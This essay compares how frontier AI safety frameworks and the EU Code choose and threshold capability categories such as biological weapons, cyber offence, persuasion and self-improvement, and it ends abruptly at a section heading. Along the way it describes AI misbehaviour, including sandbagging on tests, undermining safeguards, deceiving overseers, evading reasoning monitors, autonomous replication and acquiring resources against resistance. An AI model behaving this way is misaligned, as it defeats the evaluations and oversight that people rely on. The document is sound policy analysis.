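# Choosing the capability categories for frontier AI threat models

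## Capability categories and the lists in use in 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. The companies that build these models and the governments that regulate them worry about a fairly small set of very damaging outcomes, such as an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on a power grid, or AI systems that people can no longer shut down. To judge how close a model comes to making such outcomes possible, assessors use capability categories, which are kinds of model ability that they name, test and set thresholds for separately. Hacking and help with biological weapons are two examples. Developers disagree more about persuasion, automating AI research, and a model's ability to copy itself and stay running without human help.

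Most of the lists appear in documents that the industry calls frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a developer commits to testing for certain capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and promises to take certain actions when a model reaches one. OpenAI has published two such documents, and Google and Anthropic have one each. The European Union has put a list of four risks into the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. The lists share a core set of categories and differ on the less central ones, partly because different organizations wrote them for different purposes.

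### A threat model and its parts

Every category is based on at least one threat model, which describes a route from a model's capabilities, through an actor and a series of steps, to a specific harm. Here is an invented example.

1. Five criminals with ordinary programming skills want to extort money from electricity companies. They get hold of a capable AI model through a paid account.
2. They connect the model to software that can scan networks and run code.
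3. The model finds a flaw, unknown to the vendor, in remote-access software that hundreds of grid operators use, and writes a working attack.
4. The group launches the attack against many operators in the same winter week.
5. Power fails across several countries for most of a month, and thousands of people die.

Step 3 depends on a capability, meaning what the model can do when testers elicit its abilities as fully as practical. A public chatbot's refusal to hack something is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get better performance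 from the same model.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A model with all the skill needed for step 3 might decline the criminal group's request. Even with no criminals involved, a model on a routine testing job might attack a network it was never told to touch. Most categories concern capability alone, but OpenAI defines two of its entries by capability and propensity together. One is sandbagging, where a model's results in safety tests differ so much from its real performance that the tests lose their value. The other is undermining safeguards, which covers deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code.

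A model's affordances are the tools and access that people give it. They matter at step 2, because the same model in a chat window with no network connection could describe the attack but not carry it out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate inputs to the search for risks. This seems right, because a change in any one of them can open or close a route to harm while the other two stay the same.

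Uplift is how much the model raises the actor's chance of causing the harm, compared with what the actor could do without it. Suppose the five criminals would succeed one time in 1,000 with existing hacking tools and one time in 50 with the model. The uplift is 1.9 percentage points, or a twentyfold increase. Both figures depend on the baseline chosen for "without it". For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps last year's model from being counted among the tools the actor would have had anyway. Both companies still allow themselves to consider what rivals have already released when they decide how strong their own safeguards must be.

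A capability threshold is the level within a category at which a framework requires safeguards or other action. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The invented attack, which involves one serious flaw and targets chosen by a person, would fall under High. A model reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-protected real systems without human involvement, or if it can plan and execute novel attacks from a high-level goal. Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, like the route above, and then finding the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to complete them.

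Safeguards interrupt the route. Identity checks might keep the group out at step 1, account monitoring might catch it at step 2, and training the model to refuse would block step 3. Strong security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) closes off a way around these safeguards, because a thief with a private copy could remove the refusals.

A route belongs in a framework only if its last step causes severe harm, the level of damage that the framework is meant to prevent. Each framework sets its own threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and the blackout would meet that threshold.

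### What depends on the list

Capability categories help an assessor choose tests and safeguards. An assessor could instead track one general score and tighten every safeguard as it rose, but the score would give very little guidance about what to do next. A filter that catches questions about pathogens would do nothing about the attack on the grid operators, and an expert in laboratory work can't write a test for that attack. Google does use general benchmarks for screening, among other things, to decide whether a new version of a model needs a fresh assessment. It also expects to consider abilities that cut across domains, such as reasoning and tool use.

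OpenAI maintains a threat model for each of its main capability categories, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. For each category, OpenAI also builds or adopts tests, sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold, and specifies which safeguards then become mandatory. High capability requires safeguards before release, while Critical capability also requires them during development, regardless of the company's release plans.

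On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. A finding that Astra was by far the most persuasive model ever built would have triggered nothing comparable, because OpenAI's framework has no persuasion threshold.

Google deems the risk from a model acceptable for further development and deployment if an assessment finds that the model has reached none of the capability levels in Google's framework. Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This reasoning depends on the list of capabilities being complete, because a model can pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that the list omits.

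Developers can address a risk without listing it as a category. OpenAI handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of influence operations, and Google has a wider set of safety practices outside its framework. But developers have not committed in advance to act when an unlisted capability reaches a specified level.

### Origins in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, including whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (escaping and making copies of itself). Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to evaluate separately whether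 a model can cause extreme harm (capability) and whether it is inclined to (propensity). They also expected that extreme harm would often require several of the nine capabilities together. Most of the nine appear in current frameworks under other names. AI development has become "AI self-improvement" or "ML R&D", and self-proliferation has become "autonomous replication and adaptation". Political strategy, the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence, has no category of its own in any of the lists below.

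OpenAI turned the idea into operating rules on 18 December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework named four Tracked Risk Categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could not release a model to the public if it was still above medium after safeguards, and had to stop work on a model that was still above high. Version 2, in April 2025, kept the core idea but changed the rest. OpenAI dropped the two lower grades, which had played no part in its operations. It split model autonomy into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and kept a threshold only for self-improvement. It kept nuclear and radiological weapons only as a topic of study,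 and removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm.

### The lists side by side

The table below covers seven lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* were introduced above. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's compliance document for Californian and European rules. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes its assessments under it as risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records the latest changes to the thresholds. The table uses the February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and the August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* to represent the other developers. The last row is the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

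"Binding" means that the issuer has committed itself, or its signatories, to assess models for the entry and act on the result. "Exploratory" means that the issuer describes the entry as provisional. "Under research" means that the issuer is studying the risk and has set no threshold for it.

| List | Date | Entries and their standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | April 2025 | Binding: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
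| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Binding: cyber offence; the chemical and biological part of CBRN; the self-improvement part of loss of control. Exploratory: harmful manipulation; the rest of loss of control. Under research: the nuclear and radiological part of CBRN |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | Binding: CBRN; cyber; machine learning R&D; stealth and situational awareness. Exploratory: harmful manipulation |
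| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | As of August 2026 | Binding: chemical and biological weapons, with a separate threshold for novel ones; automated AI R&D; misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Binding: cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Binding: malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
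| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Binding for signatories: CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

"Binding" covers different degrees of obligation. The *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary promise. Signing the EU Code is also voluntary, but the Code helps companies meet their legal duties under the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the four risks.

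Every row includes weapons, but the thresholds and the types of weapons covered differ. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic relevant training, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a person. Google's threshold for severe risk, the Critical Capability Level, is uplift for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. Since April 2026 Google has also had a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for attacks that would be significant but not severe. Google's domain includes nuclear weapons, while OpenAI keeps them under research because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so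 a company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and because fissile material is hard to get.

The three leading developers all include AI research as a category but measure it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's Critical level is full automation of AI research, shown by either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's lower level covers models that have already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Its higher level covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated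 AI research between its previous risk report and the one of August 2026.

The lists differ most on risks that come from the model itself rather than from a user. Google has a single Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it knows enough about its own deployment, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic treats misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, as a separate threat model. Its risk report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which is a claim about capability, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, which is a claim about propensity. xAI based its 2025 threshold for loss of control only on propensity, requiring a rate of dishonest answers below one in two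 on the MASK benchmark. OpenAI divides these risks among four of its research entries and lists a different response for each. If a model turns out to be capable of autonomous replication, for instance, OpenAI's response is to move that entry to the main list. If a model sandbags, the response is to test it in a way that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to make a cautious upper estimate of what it can do.

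Some of these entries are capabilities and others are risks. "Cybersecurity" in the *Preparedness Framework* refers to something a model can do, for defence as well as attack. "Loss of control" in the EU Code refers to something that may happen to the people in charge, and several capabilities could cause it. The number of entries in a list is therefore a poor measure of how much the list covers. Meta chose its two entries differently, by starting with catastrophic outcomes and looking for models that would uniquely enable them.

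### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI is the clearest example of how much a document's purpose affects its list, because the company keeps two lists at once. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations, mainly California's act and the EU Code.

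OpenAI's compliance list includes harmful manipulation, but the company's own list does not. OpenAI defines the category as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The compliance document's four headings (cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control) match those in the EU Code. California's act has no manipulation category. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI therefore most likely included the manipulation heading because of the EU Code.

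Including harmful manipulation may change little in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with descriptions of what a model at each tier can do, but it has none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing a model beforehand. It said much the same about persuasion a year earlier, when it removed that category from the *Preparedness Framework*. Google has gone further by defining an exploratory level that an assessor can at least try to build a test for. A model at that level can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to the point of causing additional harm at severe scale.

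The two OpenAI documents also set different bars for harm. The compliance document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower legal bar has widened the category headings but left the capability thresholds at which OpenAI acts mostly unchanged. The compliance document's upper two tiers for chemical and biological weapons repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, as does its top tier for cyber offence.

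The compliance document groups under loss of control what the *Preparedness Framework* divides into a firm threshold for self-improvement and a set of research projects. Its tiers mix autonomy, deception and the ability to act without authorisation. A model at the second tier works at about the level of a human expert on long and complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A model at the third tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and can acquire resources against active resistance. The tiers include elements of long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication, as well as self-improvement. Only the self-improvement criteria are firm, and OpenAI warns that the others may change substantially.

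### Changes since August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the 18th. OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and much of the framework dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version appears not to have come out by 18 November. The designation of Astra in September was based on the existing Critical threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. Version 2, from April 2025, is therefore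 the list to use for OpenAI, although the company has already decided to replace it.

Some of OpenAI's newer rules do not depend on its list of capability categories. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes checks that depend on whether a model is being researched in closed test environments, used by employees or released. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These checks concern propensity and containment, and would apply whatever the model's scores in biology or hacking.

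The evidence of recent change at Anthropic is weak. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cites the Financial Times for the claim that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy in November. If that is right, the company put an existing provision into effect, which is not the same as adding or removing a category.

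## Deciding whether a capability deserves its own category

A frontier model can help people with explosives, stalking, tax fraud and hundreds of other harmful projects. Most of these will never have a threshold of their own, so whoever draws up a list needs some way to choose. The published procedures from OpenAI, Google, the EU Code of Practice and one policy researcher are detailed enough to compare. All four involve describing a route from the model to the harm. They differ on how bad the harm has to be, whether a test has to be possible, and what happens to a danger that nobody can yet measure.

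### Two sets of criteria

OpenAI starts with a broad review that draws on its own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. If the review finds that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI can make it a Tracked Category, but only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway, enabled by frontier AI, to a severe harm.
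2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. "The same outcome" includes its scale, its cost and who is able to do it.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

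The hypothetical attack on the electricity companies meets all five criteria. The route has five steps, testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, and thousands of people die. Five criminals with ordinary skills could not have carried out the attack in 2021, and the deaths come within weeks. A capability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm may become a Research Category. For these categories, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, working on tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible.

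Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He wanted to fill a gap, because companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. A tripwire capability, in his usage, is one that could pose serious catastrophic risks and should therefore trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. His five desiderata are softer than OpenAI's criteria, since he offers them as things a good tripwire should have:

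1. The tripwire connects to a plausible threat model. If people deployed the model widely without special safeguards, it would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Cutting the risk to a low level could take challenging safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle.
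5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second item has no counterpart at OpenAI. Karnofsky argues that if a developer can remove a risk quickly and cheaply, it should do so as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and that a formal commitment adds little in such cases. He reserves commitments for safeguards that need long preparation or new inventions, such as making a model refuse harmful requests reliably, protecting its weights from determined thieves, and having a credible plan against a model that seeks power.

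He applies the fifth item using three rules. He mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have, and imagines what would follow if anyone could make and run many copies of such an expert. He assumes the AI acts as a remote worker would, with a computer but no body. He also drops a candidate when another tripwire would give adequate early warning of it. He ends up with six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, and one each for persuasion and AI research.

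### Tracing paths, and a compulsory list with a search

Google works backwards from the harm. Its staff consider a wide range of risks, judge which could be significant or severe, and write specific scenarios for those. They then identify the minimal set of capabilities needed for each of the main foreseeable paths to harm. For the blackout, the set would include finding the unknown flaw and writing a working attack, but not composing the ransom demand, which the criminals can do themselves.

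A minimal set is useful because a model that lacks even one part of it can't complete that path, so a poor test result gives real reassurance. But the procedure depends heavily on how "main" and "foreseeable" are interpreted. Google's staff decide which paths qualify, and the framework has no checklist like OpenAI's that an outsider could use to check a rejected candidate.

Signatories to the EU Code must assess its four listed risks, whatever they think of the case for each, and must also search for others. The search begins with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories compile candidates from sources such as incident records, monitoring of released models and information from the EU's AI Office, then analyse the nature of each one.

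A systemic risk under the Code must have three characteristics. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and users that build on the model. Six other characteristics, including speed and difficulty of reversal, add weight but are not required. The company writes scenarios for every risk it identifies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must then keep analysing and mitigating until every identified risk is at an acceptable level.

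The open part gives companies so much discretion that two of them could search honestly and produce different lists. The European Commission says a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make application of the Code more consistent.

### How the severity bar decides the outcome

The procedures share the word "severe" or something close to it, but the amounts of harm behind it differ enormously.

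| Procedure | Deaths | Money | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A plausible threat model reaches either figure |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 | $1 billion | A foreseeable and material risk of either figure in a single incident |
| Karnofsky | No figure | More than $100 billion, or more than $10 billion | A nontrivial likelihood of the larger figure, or a substantial likelihood of the smaller |
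| Google | No figure | No figure | Severe harm for the upper level, significant harm for the lower |
| EU Code | No figure | No figure | Significant impact on the EU market |

The dollar thresholds in the two OpenAI documents differ by a factor of at least 200. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya ransomware attack caused $10 billion in damage. If a model made another NotPetya likely, the expected damage from such an attack would be ten times OpenAI's compliance threshold and about equal to Karnofsky's lower figure, but at most a twentieth of the Preparedness Framework's threshold. A pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output, exceeds every threshold in the table. This is probably a large part of why biological weapons appear on every list and why developers argue more about categories in the middle range.

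Karnofsky sets a likelihood as well as an amount of damage. If expected damage is what counts, a 20% chance of losing $10 billion is as bad as a 2% chance of losing $100 billion (percentages chosen for illustration), since both come to $2 billion. His two figures roughly follow this logic, as does the principle he gives for them, that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. OpenAI requires only one plausible threat model that reaches its bar. A high bar with a weak probability requirement can therefore admit a capability that a lower bar with a stricter requirement would exclude. Cyberattacks are nearly such a case, since OpenAI tracks them under the highest bar in the table, while Karnofsky includes them but warns that further analysis might not justify heavy investment in safeguards.

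OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms elsewhere. Google uses two levels. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google supports its assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case. A model at the lower Tracked level needs only the assessment. This seems better than a single bar, because an assessor who is unsure whether a harm would reach severe scale can still keep the category and attach lighter duties to it.

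### Nuclear weapons assistance

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to research status in 2025, even though a nuclear weapon in the wrong hands would meet any severity criterion. It had two main reasons. Fissile material is scarce and a model can't supply it, which weakens the case that the threat is "plausible". The capabilities also aren't "measurable", because a company can't build a good test of classified knowledge that it may not lawfully hold.

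The "measurable" criterion probably decides the nuclear case. A shortage of material would stop a terrorist group more reliably than a government that already has a reactor programme, so at least one route to a nuclear threat remains plausible. OpenAI's research entry also covers such a government, because it includes significantly speeding up the development of a nuclear threat while remaining undetected. If tests showed that a model could do this, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Meanwhile, it trains its models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and checks that they do.

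None of Karnofsky's six tripwires is nuclear, most likely because of his first desideratum. His case for a biological tripwire depends on the claim that someone with the right expertise could make some biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, without especially scarce materials. That argument doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. His fourth desideratum is less of an obstacle to a nuclear tripwire. He cites a precedent for testing what experts can achieve, the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A government laboratory could run a similar exercise with an AI model, even if OpenAI could not.

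Google reaches the opposite result and keeps nuclear weapons within its CBRN domain. It includes a capability if there is a foreseeable path to severe harm, even if no test for that capability is finished. The domain may cover less in practice than its name suggests, though, because Google's threshold for severe CBRN risk concerns actors with low to medium resources, who are the least likely to obtain fissile material. A model will probably reach the threshold through biology first.

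The EU Code puts CBRN on its compulsory list, so developers don't need a criterion for deciding whether to include it. The Code also addresses secrecy by accepting proxy evaluations for classified materials, which use safe tasks that resemble the secret ones. This weakens OpenAI's argument somewhat, because a developer without a perfect test can still use a proxy, even though it would be less informative than a test built by people with security clearance. OpenAI nevertheless includes no nuclear tier in its compliance document, and promises only more research and more talks with national security officials.

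### Large-scale fraud

Fraud is the reverse of nuclear weapons, because the route to harm is easy to describe but the amount of damage is doubtful. Karnofsky imagines a model that is highly useful for fraud at scale. In his scenario, early incidents lead banks and other institutions to spend more on detection, partly using the same kind of AI, and opportunities for fraud shrink before the damage becomes very large. Fraud fails his third desideratum because he counts the damage that remains after society has responded.

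This argument depends on how quickly countermeasures reduce the harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model causes $1 billion in fraud losses a month. If banks halve the monthly losses every three months, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which never exceeds $6 billion. If they halve them only every twelve months, the total for the same model approaches $24 billion and passes Karnofsky's lower figure. An assessor who uses countermeasures to reject a category is therefore making a forecast about banks, and should write down how quickly they must reduce losses for the rejection to hold. This reasoning works badly for an engineered epidemic, where the first incident could be the catastrophe.

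OpenAI's criteria explain why it has no fraud category. Fraud is plausible, and testers could measure it in controlled experiments. It may even count as net new, because OpenAI includes cost and scale in the outcome, and a model could make personalized deception far cheaper than it was in 2021. The losses might not reach hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on how many years and countries the assessor adds together. But however the losses are added up, fraud fails the fifth criterion, which requires severe harm to be immediate or irremediable. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the severe harm is the total, which builds up slowly enough for institutions to respond.

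OpenAI's compliance document has a much lower bar, but it would not clearly cover fraud. Its $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, and a million thefts of $2,000 each don't obviously count as one. Its loss-of-control category does include autonomous conduct by a model that would count as theft or extortion if a person did it. So a model that stole money on its own initiative could fall under that category, while a criminal's use of the same model to steal the same money might not.

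Under Google's procedure, whether fraud gets its own domain depends on whether it is a main path to severe harm. Google has not named fraud as a domain, and because its threshold isn't quantified, nobody outside the company can tell how close fraud came to meeting it.

Fraud has a decent chance of inclusion only under the EU Code's procedure. It is not on the Code's compulsory list, but economic security is among the examples that companies must draw on when they search for other risks, and large losses could easily affect the EU market. The decision then depends on whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The risk isn't systemic in the Code's sense if criminals do nearly as well with an older, cheaper model, but it may be if only the newest models can hold convincing conversations with a million victims at once. The company considers countermeasures later, when it estimates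 probability and severity.

### Weaknesses in the criteria

The nuclear case shows the problem with the "measurable" criterion. An assessor can leave out a grave danger because nobody has built a test for it, even though the lack of a test does not make the danger smaller. The criterion has a respectable defence, since a threshold commits a developer to act when a model reaches it, and that commitment means little if nobody can tell when this has happened. But OpenAI does not insist on clean measurement for the categories it already tracks. It decides by holistic judgement of all the evidence, with test scores as one input. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they had. It is hard to see why judgement under uncertainty should be good enough for applying a threshold but not for creating one.

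The EU Code handles hard-to-measure risks better, because it keeps them on the list and changes the form of the commitment instead. Signatories must define measurable tiers for the four listed risks, but for any further risk they find, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Karnofsky's measurability requirement is also milder than OpenAI's, because he wants a description that could guide a test, even if the test comes later.

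The criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" excludes only harms that are both slow and reversible, so a slow harm that nobody can reverse still qualifies. But somebody has to judge in advance whether a remedy will be feasible, and many remedies work only if people notice the problem in time. The most disputed use of the criteria is OpenAI's removal of persuasion. OpenAI was more lenient with AI self-improvement, which it tracks because self-improvement could bring a rapid acceleration that is hard to follow and "potentially irremediable". Since a potentially irremediable harm was enough in that case, an assessor should give every other slow harm the same benefit of the doubt. The EU Code avoids having to settle whether a harm can be remedied, because speed and difficulty of reversal raise a risk's standing but are never required.

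The "net new" criterion depends on the baseline year. OpenAI judges whether an outcome is new by comparison with 2021, but its High threshold for AI self-improvement compares researchers with their own productivity in 2024. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in 2025 that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to that threshold. A baseline fixed at 2021 will also become less reliable over time. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, an assessor who compares the present with 2021 may attribute to the model a danger that the cheaper equipment created.

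The EU Code has the opposite problem, because its baseline moves. A risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, a risk that was specific to last year's best model becomes common to dozens of ordinary ones, and a company could argue that the risk no longer qualifies. This does not affect the four compulsory risks, but a category found through the search could disappear just as the capability spreads. A fixed baseline seems better, provided the assessor revises it openly when tools other than AI have changed a lot.

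### The objection to requiring a described route

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to OpenAI's framework, and it applies to some degree to all four procedures. He thinks that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail. An assessor who works this way assumes that the risks can be listed, that each one has a specific route, and that a specific safeguard will block it. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work for models that do nothing people couldn't anticipate. But he argues that it fails against a system that is smarter or better informed than the assessor, because such a system may find a route the assessor never considered.

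He objects that OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer treats "unknown unknowns" as a concern in their own right, as the 2023 version did, and instead has the company revise its list once a new risk becomes known. He also objects to the demotion of autonomous replication. OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny a Tracked Category receives. He argues that a risk can remain even when there is little research on it, and that OpenAI should define thresholds for such capabilities anyway and judge them qualitatively until better tests exist.

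Research Categories partly answer the objection. They let OpenAI keep working on a danger whose route to harm is still vague, and promote it to a Tracked Category when the threat model improves. Autonomous replication, for example, has a name, a definition and people working on it. But a Research Category has no capability threshold, and neither list can include a capability that nobody has imagined.

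The other reply is that each category needs experts, tests, safeguards and senior staff time. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels specifically to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. More categories also produce more false alarms. Suppose each category's tests have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, independently of the others. With four categories, about 19% of harmless models would trigger at least one alarm. With twenty, about 64% would, and staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

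Acting on an alarm can delay training and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical cybersecurity level. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. These measures may well have been justified for a real danger in a well-studied category, but a developer that took them for every vague worry would probably abandon its framework.

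The cost argument is a good reason to keep the list of thresholds short, and a described route is a sensible requirement for adding a capability to it. But the cost argument is a much weaker reason to make every safeguard depend on the list. OpenAI's newer checks partly reflect this view, since they don't depend on the list. The measures OpenAI described when it announced the pause include isolating models from the internet and monitoring their reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI adopted them largely because of hacking, which is a described route, but isolation also hinders a model pursuing a plan that nobody had thought of. Developers have to rely on general protections like these, and on open-ended searches for unknown risks, to deal with dangers that nobody has foreseen.

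## Own category, part of another, or a condition on every result

After deciding that a capability matters, an assessor still has to decide how to list it. Suppose the model in the electricity example also phones a technician at one of the grid operators and talks him into giving up a password, and that it can tell safety tests from real use and performs worse in tests. Hacking plainly deserves a category with its own tests and thresholds. The phone call could be a step in the hacking threat model. The ability to recognise tests makes every test score less trustworthy, though it doesn't itself harm the grid, so the assessor could list it as a condition on all the other results.

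### What each form is good for

Giving a capability its own category commits the developer to test for it regularly and to act when a model reaches a stated level. This suits a capability that can cause severe harm more or less on its own, or one that contributes to so many routes to harm that no other category's team would test it properly. Of the three options, it also takes the most expert time and produces the most false alarms.

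Listing a capability as a step inside another category takes less work and lets testers see how much of the capability is enough. The model in the example only has to be persuasive enough to fool one technician. OpenAI uses this approach in its definition of long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long enough series of actions to complete a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The definition includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access) where the attack needs it. Persuasion, which OpenAI removed as a category, therefore remains in its framework as a step. OpenAI's biological tests follow the same pattern. They cover five stages from the first idea to the release of a weapon, and an ability such as ordering materials online matters because it contributes to one of those stages.

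If a capability is treated only as a step in other categories, nobody is responsible for it as a whole. If persuasion is a step in hacking, in fraud and in buying laboratory supplies, three teams may each test a narrow version of it, and none of them will notice that the model has become extremely good at persuasion in general. A step also disappears from the assessment if the developer drops the category that contains it. An assessor who lists the capability as both a step and a category has to avoid counting the same attack twice when adding up the risks.

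A condition needs no severity threshold because it affects the evidence for other results. OpenAI allows for such capabilities in its description of Research Categories, some of which pose no direct risk but could weaken safeguards the company relies on elsewhere. With a condition, one rule covers every category, so the biology and hacking teams don't each have to invent their own correction. But staff can easily note a condition in a report and then ignore it, so it only works if the assessor writes down in advance what will happen to the other results when the condition holds.

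### Splitting model autonomy and cyber

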